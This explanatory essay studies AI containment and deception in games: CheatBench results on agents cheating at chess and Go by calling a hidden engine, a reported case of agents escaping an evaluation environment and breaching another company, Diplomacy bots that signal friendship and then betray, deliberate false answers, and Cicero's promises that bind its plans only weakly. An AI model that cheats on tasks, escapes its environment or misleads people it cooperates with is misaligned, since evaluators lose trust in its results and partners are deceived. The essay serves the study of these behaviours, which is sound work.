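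The radio is hard to rule out, because every chess program runs on circuits. Arbital makes the same point about tic-tac-toe, where a program could do better than a draw against a competent person only by something like using its transistors as a radio, getting onto the Internet and paying a bystander to punch the person in the face. A program with no channel except its moves would have to run on a computer that gave off no heat and drew no power, and no such computer exists.

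The premise can be repaired by requiring only that a program have no other channel it can control. A pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational influence on the Moon, but, as Arbital notes, an AI could not isolate any part of that influence and control it. AlphaZero very probably meets this condition. Its search considers only positions that legal moves can produce, and its training adjusted the network according to the results of games, so neither process looked for ways to use the hardware. But this conclusion depends on knowing how AlphaZero works, unlike the guarantee that a chess bishop stays on one colour.

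The premises therefore hold exactly for chess as an abstract game, but only approximately for a computer playing it. The approximation is very good for Deep Blue or AlphaGo, but it could be much worse for a program with more connections to its surroundings.

### Two ways to connect a language model to a chess game

Language models make it possible to see what the connections contribute, because researchers can let similar systems play the same game through different interfaces.

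Game Arena, a platform run by the data-science site Kaggle, tightly limits what a language model can do in a chess game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes matches among 11 models, with 40 games for each pair. On every turn, the software gives the model the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. The model must return one move in standard chess notation. If its answer is illegal or unreadable, the software replies only that the move is invalid. After four failed attempts on the same turn, the model loses the game. The models have no tools and can't send messages to their opponents.

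AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of moves, but a language model can write anything, including a bribe or a threat, so the software discards everything except a legal move. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game on average to produce legal moves, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. One common mistake was to ignore a check and leave the king under attack. None of these illegal moves reached the board, so the first premise of the containment argument held for the worst players as well as the best.

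When a model explains its reasoning, Game Arena also stores the explanation and shows it to spectators beside the board. The opponent never receives it, so it can't affect the game.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives language models a wider interface. It is a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that measures how often AI agents cheat when they have the chance. In its board-game tests, an agent has to win at chess or Go from a favourable position against another model. The task wording makes clear that the agent should play the game itself, but the agent can find its opponent's configuration, which reveals the address of a game engine. Sending a request to that address counts as cheating, even if it doesn't help.

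| Agent | Chess and Go attempts that involved cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

A score of zero in this table is weak evidence of honesty. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on every attempt in five of CheatBench's other categories. The rates also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model and passes its actions to the computer. Claude Opus 5, an older model, never cheated in these games with Anthropic's own harness but cheated 26% of the time with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 25% to 57.5% with the same change.

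The wording of the task also affects how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues adapted their chess test from one by Dean Valentine, which asked the agent to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They thought this left it unclear whether the agent could use an engine. When they changed the wording to ask the agent to demonstrate its chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Some of what looks like cheating under the original wording may therefore have been a reasonable reading of the instructions.

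The two projects tested different models and gave them different instructions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the interface. Game Arena's models were also older, and Phan and colleagues found that older models cheat less, at least in the four non-game tasks where they compared them. But Game Arena's interface gave models no engine to call, so none could use one, whatever its character or instructions. In CheatBench, whether a model played fairly depended on the model, the harness and the choice of one sentence in the instructions.

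The only harm in CheatBench's games was an unfair win in a test. The harm was small because the researchers had put nothing more important within reach, not because of the rules of chess. Phan and colleagues recall that agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation broke out of their test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Those agents were not playing a board game, but they too had a task with a score, on a computer connected to other systems.

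### Programs that represent only the board

Someone might object that AlphaGo is harmless because it represents only stones on a grid, not because of its interface. It has no concept of a referee, a bank account or an Internet connection, so it could not form a plan involving them even if it had the means to carry one out. Language models learn about all these things from text, which would explain why some of them look for an engine to call.

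AlphaGo has both a narrow interface and a narrow view of the world, so its example can't show which of them keeps a surprising move on the board. Game Arena's models have a narrow interface but know much more about the world. They have read about bribery, hacking and cheating at chess, yet they could still do nothing to the game except make a legal move or forfeit. A narrow interface is therefore enough to contain the game even when the player knows a great deal about the outside world, except for any effect its explanations have on spectators.

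It is less clear whether ignorance of anything beyond the board would be enough on its own to keep a program's moves on it. To test this, researchers would have to give a program that represents only the board an interface that reaches beyond it. They could, for example, add an output to AlphaZero's policy network that sends the current position to a stronger engine and plays the engine's reply. AlphaZero's search requires the position that follows each action, so the researchers would have to either supply that information or switch to a training method that learns only from the results of games. They could then measure how often the program used the extra output.

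If harmlessness comes from ignorance, the program should make no particular use of the output, because it doesn't know what an engine is. If harmlessness comes from the interface, the program should use the output more and more, because doing so wins games. The second result seems far more likely, since training by trial and error strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the program understands why. Wang and colleagues' first attacker started from a random network and still learned to win through a quirk of the scoring rules. Dharna and colleagues devote part of their collection to agents that exploited bugs in their training environments or escaped the limits their developers intended.

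A program that represents only the board could learn to press a button that helps it win, but it could hardly plan a sequence of steps through an unfamiliar computer system without having practised them. The agents in CheatBench had to find a configuration file, work out that the address in it belonged to an engine, and write a suitable request. To test fairly how much knowledge of computer systems matters, researchers could give the same language models the same chess task through both interfaces, then repeat the wide version with the engine's address behind an unlabelled button. If models that never went looking for the engine pressed the button whenever it helped them win, their earlier restraint would have come from not knowing the engine was there.

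## Bluffs and signals in games without free speech

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so they can hide only their plans. Poker players also hide their cards, and Diplomacy players hide their orders until everyone reveals them. In these games, a legal move can mislead an opponent about the hidden cards or orders even when nobody speaks.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls a program deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs in others while pursuing some goal other than telling the truth. The program doesn't need beliefs or desires of its own. One example in the paper is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map. AlphaStar learned to distract opponents by sending troops to an area it was not going to attack. Another is Pluribus, which bluffed human poker players into folding.

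### Why a poker player has to bluff

When one poker player bets, the opponent must either match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). A bluff is a bet on a hand that will probably lose if the opponent calls. Even a player who knows nothing about the opponent has to bluff, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and one bet remains. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and knows which. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet $100 or bet nothing, in which case the stronger hand wins the pot.

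If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can fold to every bet. The bettor then wins $100 with the strong hand and nothing with the worthless one, for an average of $50. If the bettor bets every time, the caller should always call. The bettor then wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which also averages $50.

The best policy lies in between. Let P be the pot, B the bet, and x the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand, so its average gain is

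x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

This equals zero, which is also what the caller gets by folding, when

x = B / (P + 2B)

If the pot and the bet are $100 each, and strong and worthless hands are equally likely, the bettor should bet every strong hand and half of the worthless ones, so that one third of the bets are bluffs. The caller then does equally well by calling or folding, and the bettor averages $75 either way. No other strategy with a $100 bet guarantees as much.

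A caller who knows this policy will correctly believe that one bet in three is a bluff. The bluff hides the bettor's hand, but it doesn't mislead the caller about the odds. It creates a false belief only in a caller who underestimates how often the bettor bluffs. Park and colleagues' definition therefore fits bluffs against an inexperienced opponent better than bluffs against a perfect one.

### Libratus's overbets

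The same calculation shows what happens when the bettor chooses a different amount.

| Bet into a $100 pot | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the caller should call | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% | $67 |
| $100 | 33% | 50% | $75 |
| $150 | 37.5% | 40% | $80 |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 1% | $99.50 |

In this example, a bigger bet is always better for the bettor, because the caller has to risk more to find out whether it is a bluff.

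Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, describes such bets in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. With $100 in the pot, he says, people would bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000. A bet larger than the pot is called an overbet. Brown remembers professionals with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, wondering whether Libratus had the best one. He took their difficulty as a sign that the program was playing well. The example suggests why, since thinking for longer doesn't help if calling and folding have the same average result.

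Real poker is more complicated, because a bettor rarely knows which hand is better. A huge bet may make opponents fold every weaker hand and call only with a stronger one. Brown says overbets work only in the right situations and with the right mix of hands. Top players had long avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. Since the match, overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

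At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, whereas a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, as we would expect if Libratus played close to an equilibrium policy, which doesn't have to be secret to work.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations. But Bakhtin and colleagues cite Libratus as a success for self-play without human data. Libratus could find overbets without any information about what professionals expected, although the professionals' lack of practice against such bets probably made them more effective.

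### How Diplodocus keeps to human conventions

A bluff can work against any opponent, but a signal of friendship works only if the other player recognises it. DORA, which learned without human games, had trouble with such signals. One Diplomacy expert who reviewed its games for Bakhtin and colleagues said it made some good supporting moves but didn't seem to account for people's vindictiveness.

Diplodocus learns human conventions from an anchor policy, which is a neural network that imitates the orders people give. Its planning balances the expected score against the distance from this policy. If π is the policy under consideration, τ is the anchor policy and u(π) is the expected score, the program tries to maximise

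u(π) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. After many rounds of planning, the probability of each action a is roughly proportional to

τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the action's average estimated score.

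Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is higher by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.1, the program chooses B about 12% of the time, so it plays much like people do. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B 45% of the time, and if λ is 0.001, it almost always chooses B.

On most turns, Diplodocus plans as though each player's λ could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. It considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and computes an approximate equilibrium, then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they did this because the other players don't know what type of player Diplodocus is. The program can therefore plan around people who expect fairly ordinary play, and depart from such play whenever it expects even a slightly better score from doing so. This is also useful for betraying people, although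 the researchers wanted a strong player that could cooperate with them.

### A friendly neighbour that attacked

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early in the game, Italy moved into one of Austria's home supply centres, which players often treat as an act of war. Italy then built two fleets, which can't enter inland provinces such as Vienna and Budapest. It also kept ordering its units to support Austrian units in place, although this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these orders to mean "I want to work with you". When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls a crippling attack.

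Diplodocus's search looks only one turn ahead, so it can't have planned the whole sequence of winning his trust and then exploiting it. The support orders may have come from the anchor policy, since people give such orders too, and they sacrifice little when a unit has no better move. Training may also have led the value function to give higher values to positions that tend to follow friendly signals. In either case, Diplodocus may not have decided to attack until Austria became vulnerable. One of the experts noticed that a version of Diplodocus seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn.

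Zijlstra still ended up with a false belief about what Italy would do, and Diplodocus benefited from it. Whether Diplodocus was deceptive in Park and colleagues' sense depends on whether it did this regularly, and one player's memory of one game isn't enough to show that.

Bakhtin and colleagues gave three experts 28 games each to review, seven from each of four programs, without revealing which program was which. One expert said that Diplodocus-Low, one of the two versions of Diplodocus, signalled alliances "in very human ways", through both its supports and the units it built. Another, who reviewed different games, thought many of its signals were meaningless. BRBot, a program trained to score as well as possible against imitations of human players, signalled to all its neighbours at once. An expert pointed out that this was no better than signalling to none of them, and said it seemed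 "a little duplicitous" because BRBot still attacked when it had the chance.

Bayes' rule makes the expert's point precise. After a signal, the odds that a neighbour is friendly are

odds before the signal × Pr(signal | friendly) / Pr(signal | hostile)

Suppose that, in a player's experience, 60% of friendly neighbours send support orders like Italy's, but only 20% of hostile ones do. Such orders then triple the odds that a neighbour is friendly. If a program sends them to everyone, they should not change the odds. A player who still triples the odds will trust the program too much, just as a poker player who underestimates how often opponents bluff will fold too often.

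True signals can also help a player. Diplodocus often played Germany with an unusual number of fleets, which it used to attack Scandinavia. This left Germany's western border weak, but Zijlstra says most French players didn't attack because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. He doesn't suggest that they were wrong.

### Promises in a fixed vocabulary

Players can also negotiate with a fixed set of messages. In 2002 a group of programmers began the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, so their programs could play one another. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* uses three-letter codes and divides messages into levels. Level 0 has no negotiation, level 10 adds peace and alliances, and level 20 adds proposals about particular orders. Higher levels, up to 130, add messages such as accusations, conditional offers and explanations.

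For example, PRP(PCE(ENG FRA)) proposes peace between England and France. Since a peace proposal must name at least two of the seven powers, there are 120 combinations.

*Coding Press*, a set of programming notes last revised in 2013, explains how a DAIDE program called Albert uses these messages. Albert can accept a proposal, reject it or reply that it won't say. If it agrees to peace, it treats certain moves as a breach, such as moving a unit into one of Albert's supply centres or supporting another unit's move there.

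Albert can also give a false answer. It starts each game with a random tendency to deceive. When an enemy makes a proposal that Albert would honestly reject, it sometimes says yes, depending on this tendency and another random number. It is honest with allies and neutral players, and according to the notes, it doesn't yet make deceitful proposals of its own. The false yes is close to a lie, but it requires only one word from a short list, and Albert's programmer deliberately wrote the rule that produces it.

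### Agents that make and break agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied when programs gain by breaking agreements in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). They started with agents that had learned no-press Diplomacy from human games and then through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They added procedures for making agreements, called contracts, without changing the original policy and value networks.

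A contract between two players specifies which actions each may take on the next turn. Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds:

- **Peace.** Each player decides whether to offer peace to each of the others, and a contract exists if both players in a pair offer it. Neither may then attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so.
- **Joint orders.** A player can propose one contract to each of the others, specifying every order that both of them would give. Each player then chooses a contract from those it has proposed or received, and a deal requires both players to choose the same one.

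The agents judge a possible contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. For joint orders, they look for a contract that gives a high value of

(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two players' estimated chances of winning with the contract, and d₁ and d₂ are their chances without it. Suppose that each player has a 10% chance without a deal. A contract that raised their chances to 18% and 11% would score 8 × 1 = 8, while one that raised them to 14% and 13% would score 4 × 3 = 12. The agents would prefer the second contract, which the other player is also more likely to accept.

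At first, the agents had to keep their contracts. In sets of 10,000 games, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't. The largest advantage from peace contracts alone was 56%.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their contracts. One type ignored its contracts when choosing orders. A more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the contract, then broke its own side whenever that seemed to improve its chances. The sophisticated agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

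Both types negotiated exactly like the honest agents, judging each contract as though both sides would keep it. They had no plan to break an agreement when they made it, and they chose their orders afterwards. In this way they resemble Diplodocus more than Albert, whose program has the honest answer and replaces it. The partner is misled in all three cases, so an agent can be unreliable without strictly lying.

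The researchers also built two defences into the honest agents. Some agents stopped making agreements with any player who had broken a contract with them. Others punished that player for the rest of the game by choosing orders to maximise

own chance of winning − the contract-breaker's chance of winning

Refusing further agreements with players who broke contracts greatly reduced the advantage of breaking them, and punishing those players reduced it further. When most players were willing to punish, the contract-breakers won less often than the punishers.

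Next, Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent playing against six punishing agents to choose the best time to break a contract. It kept every contract until the immediate gain was large enough and the players it might provoke were weak enough. They tried different thresholds for these two conditions, with more than 40,000 games per combination. The most successful agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, or 99.7% of its contracts for joint orders.

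| | Peace | Joint orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage in winning over the punishing agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

These results show that a high rate of kept promises can be misleading. The agent was reliable on almost every turn, but it broke its word when doing so was most valuable and its partners could do least about it. Kramár and colleagues note that human Diplomacy players sometimes do the same.

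The defence may also be hard to maintain. Punishing another player hurts the punisher too, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents might gain slightly by ceasing to punish or by breaking contracts themselves. They suggest that repeated games between the same players, or a record of each player's reputation, could make cooperation more stable.

### Listed orders with unlisted meanings

In all these games, a player can send a false signal only by choosing from a fixed list of actions. A bet can mislead an opponent about the bettor's cards, and a contract can mislead a partner about the next turn's orders. Support orders and new fleets can mislead a neighbour about a player's plans. Players can lose only supply centres or, in poker, the money at stake.

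But players can read a meaning into a listed action that the rules don't define. The rules of Diplomacy define the effect of supporting a neighbour's unit, but players may also take the support as an offer of friendship. DAIDE's server has codes for whether an order succeeded and for the ways it could fail. It could have reported that Italy's pointless supports succeeded, but not that they had also won over Austria.

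Two players who agreed on a code beforehand could even use orders to spell out words. A unit has about as many valid orders as the English alphabet has letters, so they could send about one letter per unit each turn. They would play terribly, but they could communicate anything they liked despite the limited set of actions.

How much an action can communicate depends on who receives it. Kramár and colleagues' agents use a contract only to decide what to do in the game, so a false promise can affect only those decisions. A person can read much more into an order, but only by using a convention or a code. The players in Diplodocus's no-press tournament were anonymous, so they had to rely on conventions that Diplomacy players already shared. Those conventions let Italy seem friendly, but didn't let it give Austria a false reason for its first attack or invent a story about Russia.

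## How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero wrote its messages in ordinary English, which allowed it to give a neighbour a reason for an attack or invent a story about Russia. A planner chose its orders on the board, and a separate language model wrote messages to go with them.

Meta AI's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), describes the process in four steps. First, Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations so far. Second, a planning algorithm improves those predictions and uses them to form an intent, which consists of the planned orders for the message's sender and recipient. Third, the language model writes several candidate messages to match the intent. Fourth, filters reject candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or are bad strategy.

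For example, if Cicero is playing Austria and plans to attack Bohemia with Italy's help, the intent for a message to Italy contains the move from Vienna to Bohemia and the Italian order that supports it. The language model might use this intent to write a request for support.

### Training the language model

Bakhtin and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Players exchanged 12,901,662 messages in 40,408 of these games.

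The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had already learned to restore damaged passages of Internet text. They then trained it to predict each Diplomacy message from the sender's conversations with the other six players, the board, the recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, they always set the rating to 5 so the model would imitate roughly the best 20% of players.

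For each message, training reduces the quantity

− Σ log p(y_k | x, z, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

Here y_k is the k-th token of the message, x is the situation, z is the intent, and p is the probability the model assigns to y_k given x, z and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over all the tokens, and it is small when the model assigns a high probability to the message the player actually wrote. Without z, the model would only imitate what a good player might send in that situation, regardless of Cicero's plan. Including z lets the planner change the message by changing the intent.

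The model's input holds at most 2,048 tokens, so the oldest messages drop out. One of Cicero's developers, answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 from the account MetaAI_Official, said this typically left a few turns' worth of conversation.

### Labelling messages with plans

The game records contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to supply an intent for every message. They defined a message's intent as the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give, on the current turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more.

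The orders the two players went on to give would often be the wrong label for a message, because a player who promises support may be lying or may change plans after a later message. If a false promise were labeled with the attack that followed, the language model would learn that promising support is a normal way to express a plan to attack.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as labels. To label each message, they gave the model the conversation only up to that message. They also added an invented ending in which both players wrote "I've entered those orders", so that the model would predict orders as though the two had just reached an agreement.

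They trained this second model only on turns that seemed truthful. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how they identified such turns without any examples that people had marked as lies. They took an early dialogue model and calculated how likely it was that a player would begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". The lie score of a turn is

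L = max over i and j of Σ P(m, from i to j | s′, D)

where m is one of a set of accusations, i is the player who makes it and j is the player who receives it. D is the turn's dialogue and s′ is the state of the game after the turn. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

The researchers chose the 5% cut-off, so it doesn't measure how often people lie in Diplomacy. The score probably misses lies that nobody would complain about, including those the victim never discovers.

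To test the labels, the researchers identified by hand the orders that 194 messages referred to. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" refers to an order for the army in Munich. The simplest version of the labelling model predicted the right orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%. The last step added only about eight correct predictions, so the test is weak evidence that removing those turns mattered.

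The labelling model then labelled every message in the records, including the lies. A false promise of support usually received the label "support", because that was what it appeared to mean. The language model could therefore learn to match words to plans even from dishonest players. The honesty of its messages would depend on whether the planner gave it Cicero's real plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate how plans affect messages by giving Cicero three different plans in the same position, where it plays England. Cicero asks France for support when it plans to take Belgium itself, and offers support when it plans to help France take Belgium. The third plan sends an army to Norway and a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it minds the army in Norway. It asks Russia the same question, word for word, under the plan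 to help France, which doesn't include a move into the Barents Sea.

### Predicting what people will do

A model that only imitates people is easy to manipulate. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which an imitation model playing England had a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model's probability of sending it there rose to 85%. People usually write such messages after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of the move.

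Cicero corrects its predictions with piKL, a planning algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues developed for Diplomacy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They had first found that a search that stays close to an imitation of human play can predict people better than the imitation alone. In chess, a model imitating players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2% of such players' moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised the figure from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but well beyond the margin of error, and search also made the programs much stronger. Search probably improves the predictions because good players also look ahead. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted people's orders as accurately as imitation did, while playing substantially better.

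Diplodocus used a version of the same method. In piKL, each player i seeks a policy that maximises

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π_i is player i's policy for the turn, and π_−i stands for the policies of all the other players.
- u_i is player i's expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, if everyone follows those policies. Cicero estimates it with a value function.
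- τ_i is the anchor policy, which gives the probability that a person in player i's place would choose each action.
- D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π_i departs from the anchor policy, as in Diplodocus.
- λ is the anchor strength, which sets the penalty for departing.

The algorithm works in rounds. On round t, it first computes the value of each action against the policies it predicted for the other players in the previous round:

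Q_i^(t−1)(a) = u_i(a, π_−i^(t−1))

It then finds the policy that would maximise U_i against those predictions:

π_i^Δt(a) ∝ τ_i(a) exp( Q_i^(t−1)(a) / λ )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program rescales the results to add up to one. The symbol π_i^Δt stands for the new policy that round t contributes. Finally, the algorithm averages the new policies with the old ones:

π^t = ((t − 1)/t) π^(t−1) + (1/t) π^Δt

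π without a subscript stands for all the players' policies. On the first round the prediction is the new policy, on the second it is an equal mix of the old prediction and the new policy, and on the hundredth the new policy makes up 1% of it. Jacob and colleagues proved that a process of this kind settles into an equilibrium in which no player could increase U_i by changing only their own policy.

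Suppose that an ally of Cicero's can either support it or attack it. Given their conversation, the anchor policy puts the probability of support at 0.8 and the probability of attack at 0.2. The ally's expected score is 0.10 after supporting Cicero and 0.13 after attacking. With λ at 0.01, one update gives a probability of attack of

0.2 e^13 / (0.8 e^10 + 0.2 e^13) ≈ 0.83

With λ at 0.1, it gives

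0.2 e^1.3 / (0.8 e^1 + 0.2 e^1.3) ≈ 0.25

Cicero therefore expects a calculating ally to attack and an ally who plays by habit to keep its word. It usually can't tell which kind it faces, so in each round it draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, scaled somewhat for how uncertain the position is.

The conversation affects these predictions through the anchor policy. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and has just offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees and asks France to pull back a fleet, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and pulls back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England asks France to give up Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because withdrawing them would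 make it too vulnerable.

### Planning around private conversations

Before running piKL, Cicero has to reduce the number of possible actions. It collects up to 60 candidates for each player, half from the anchor policy and half from a policy trained by self-play, and keeps the 35 that are most likely under the anchor policy.

The conversations are private, so if Cicero and Austria have agreed to attack France, Cicero shouldn't predict that France will prepare for the attack. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each. In each run, it uses the board, recent orders, and only those messages it has exchanged with that player. It takes the remaining five players' actions from the self-play policy.

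This leaves out agreements among the other players. Suppose that Germany has secretly agreed to support a French move into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. If it predicts each player separately, with equal odds for the two provinces, half of its predictions will have Germany supporting the wrong move. Cicero corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and giving each one the weight

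w(a) = π_RL(a) / Π π_RL(a_j)

where a is the combination, a_j is player j's part of it and π_RL is the policy from self-play. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination. The denominator multiplies the players' separate probabilities, as though they had chosen independently. In this example, if the self-play policy always matches German support to the French move, each matching combination gets a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2, and each mismatch gets 0.

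### How weakly promises bind Cicero's orders

Once Cicero has predicted what everyone else will do, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

u(a, π_−i) + λ log τ(a)

with λ at 0.003. The first term is Cicero's expected score, and the second favours actions that a person would be likely to take after the same conversation.

Suppose Cicero faces the choice in the earlier example, with the same numbers. Supporting its ally scores 0.10 + 0.003 log 0.8, or about 0.099. Attacking scores 0.13 + 0.003 log 0.2, or about 0.125, so Cicero attacks.

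If Cicero has promised support, the promise affects this calculation directly only through the anchor policy. People who make such promises usually keep them, so the promise raises τ for support and lowers it for attack. But the logarithm and the small λ leave it with little weight. Cicero breaks the promise if the attack's expected score is higher by more than λ times the logarithm of the odds:

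| Anchor policy's odds of support to attack | Gain that is enough for Cicero to attack |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.004 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.014 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 22,000 to 1 | 0.030 |

A gain of about a tenth of an even share of the score is enough to make Cicero attack, even when the anchor policy gives support a 99% probability. In the example, Cicero would keep its promise only if the anchor policy made support about 22,000 times as likely as an attack.

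A promise can also make breaking it more attractive. If the ally is likely to believe the promise, Cicero predicts that the ally will leave a province undefended, which raises the value of attacking there.

Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller λ for Cicero's own choice than for most of its predictions about other players. They wanted Cicero to treat conversations as evidence of what others would do, but be free to depart from typical human play when that play was poor. This is a sensible way to try to win, but it means Cicero predicts that conversations will constrain its partners more than they constrain its own play.

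### Choosing what to write about

For the current turn, Cicero's part of the intent is always the action it plans to take. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximises Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, at the risk of giving away its plans. Cicero has no planning step that looks for the most useful thing to claim regardless of whether it is true.

The recipient's part of the intent is a suggestion. Cicero considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely action, under both piKL and a model of what people in that position would write about. It then picks the one with the highest expected score for itself. A suggestion may still be good for the recipient, because piKL gives more weight to actions that benefit the player who takes them. In another answer from MetaAI_Official, a developer said the language model could suggest good moves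 to people because the planner had already found them.

Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. A promise can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but no longer match a minute later, after another player makes a better offer. Nothing requires Cicero to tell the first player about the change. On Reddit, the developers described this as Cicero changing its mind, and said that Cicero didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

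In fast games, Cicero's messages could be slightly out of date when it sent them, because each took 10 to 30 seconds to write and other messages often arrived in the meantime. Brown and colleagues therefore used a separate machine for the conversation with each opponent, and let only that opponent's messages interrupt the writing. If Russia sent a message while Cicero was writing to Italy, Cicero might change its plans but still send Italy a message based on the old ones.

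Cicero's promises about later turns are not based on a plan. To save computing time, and because the future of a game is so uncertain, the researchers took this part of the intent from the model of what people would write about. That model starts from the planned orders for the current turn and adds orders that people would be likely to mention next. It learned from labels that record what human messages appear to mean, so it imitates what players said they would do, even when they were lying. When Cicero promised to help an ally next year, it was making the kind of promise that people make in that position, before its planner had evaluated whether to keep it.

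Cicero's intent only partly determined whether it sent a message. A model trained on human games decided whether to write to each player without seeing the intent. It sent too few messages, since the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many as the average player, so the researchers added two rules. The first made Cicero try to write to every player at the start of each turn in the game's first two years, including players it was about to attack. The second made it try to write to a player whenever its first intent of the turn had Cicero or that player supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages.

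### Rejecting bad messages

The language model made many mistakes, such as describing moves that had never happened. Bakhtin and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from messages with errors. The researchers created the errors by, for example, replacing Paris with Picardy, changing numbers, or having a weaker model fill in missing words. If any classifier was confident enough that a message was nonsense, Cicero discarded it. Together, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages that experts had checked. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they examined.

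A second filter checks messages against Cicero's plan. A model estimates the probability of the planned orders given the conversation so far, then estimates it again as though Cicero had sent the candidate message. If the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards it. If Cicero planned to stay in Vienna, a promise to leave would probably fail this test, but a message that avoided the subject would probably pass because it would hardly change the estimate.

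This filter caught 13 of the 20 test messages that contradicted the intent (65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%), but it also removed 24% of the others. Brown and colleagues used the same test messages to set the threshold, which tends to make a filter look better than it is.

The value filter addresses the risk of giving away too much. Cicero writes eight candidate messages and, for each candidate m, calculates

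value of m = u(a*, π_m)

where a* is Cicero's planned action and π_m is the policy that piKL predicts for the recipient after reading m. The filter acts only if the highest and lowest values differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, which the researchers intended to happen about 15% of the time. It then drops the three lowest-scoring messages, and Cicero picks one of the others at random.

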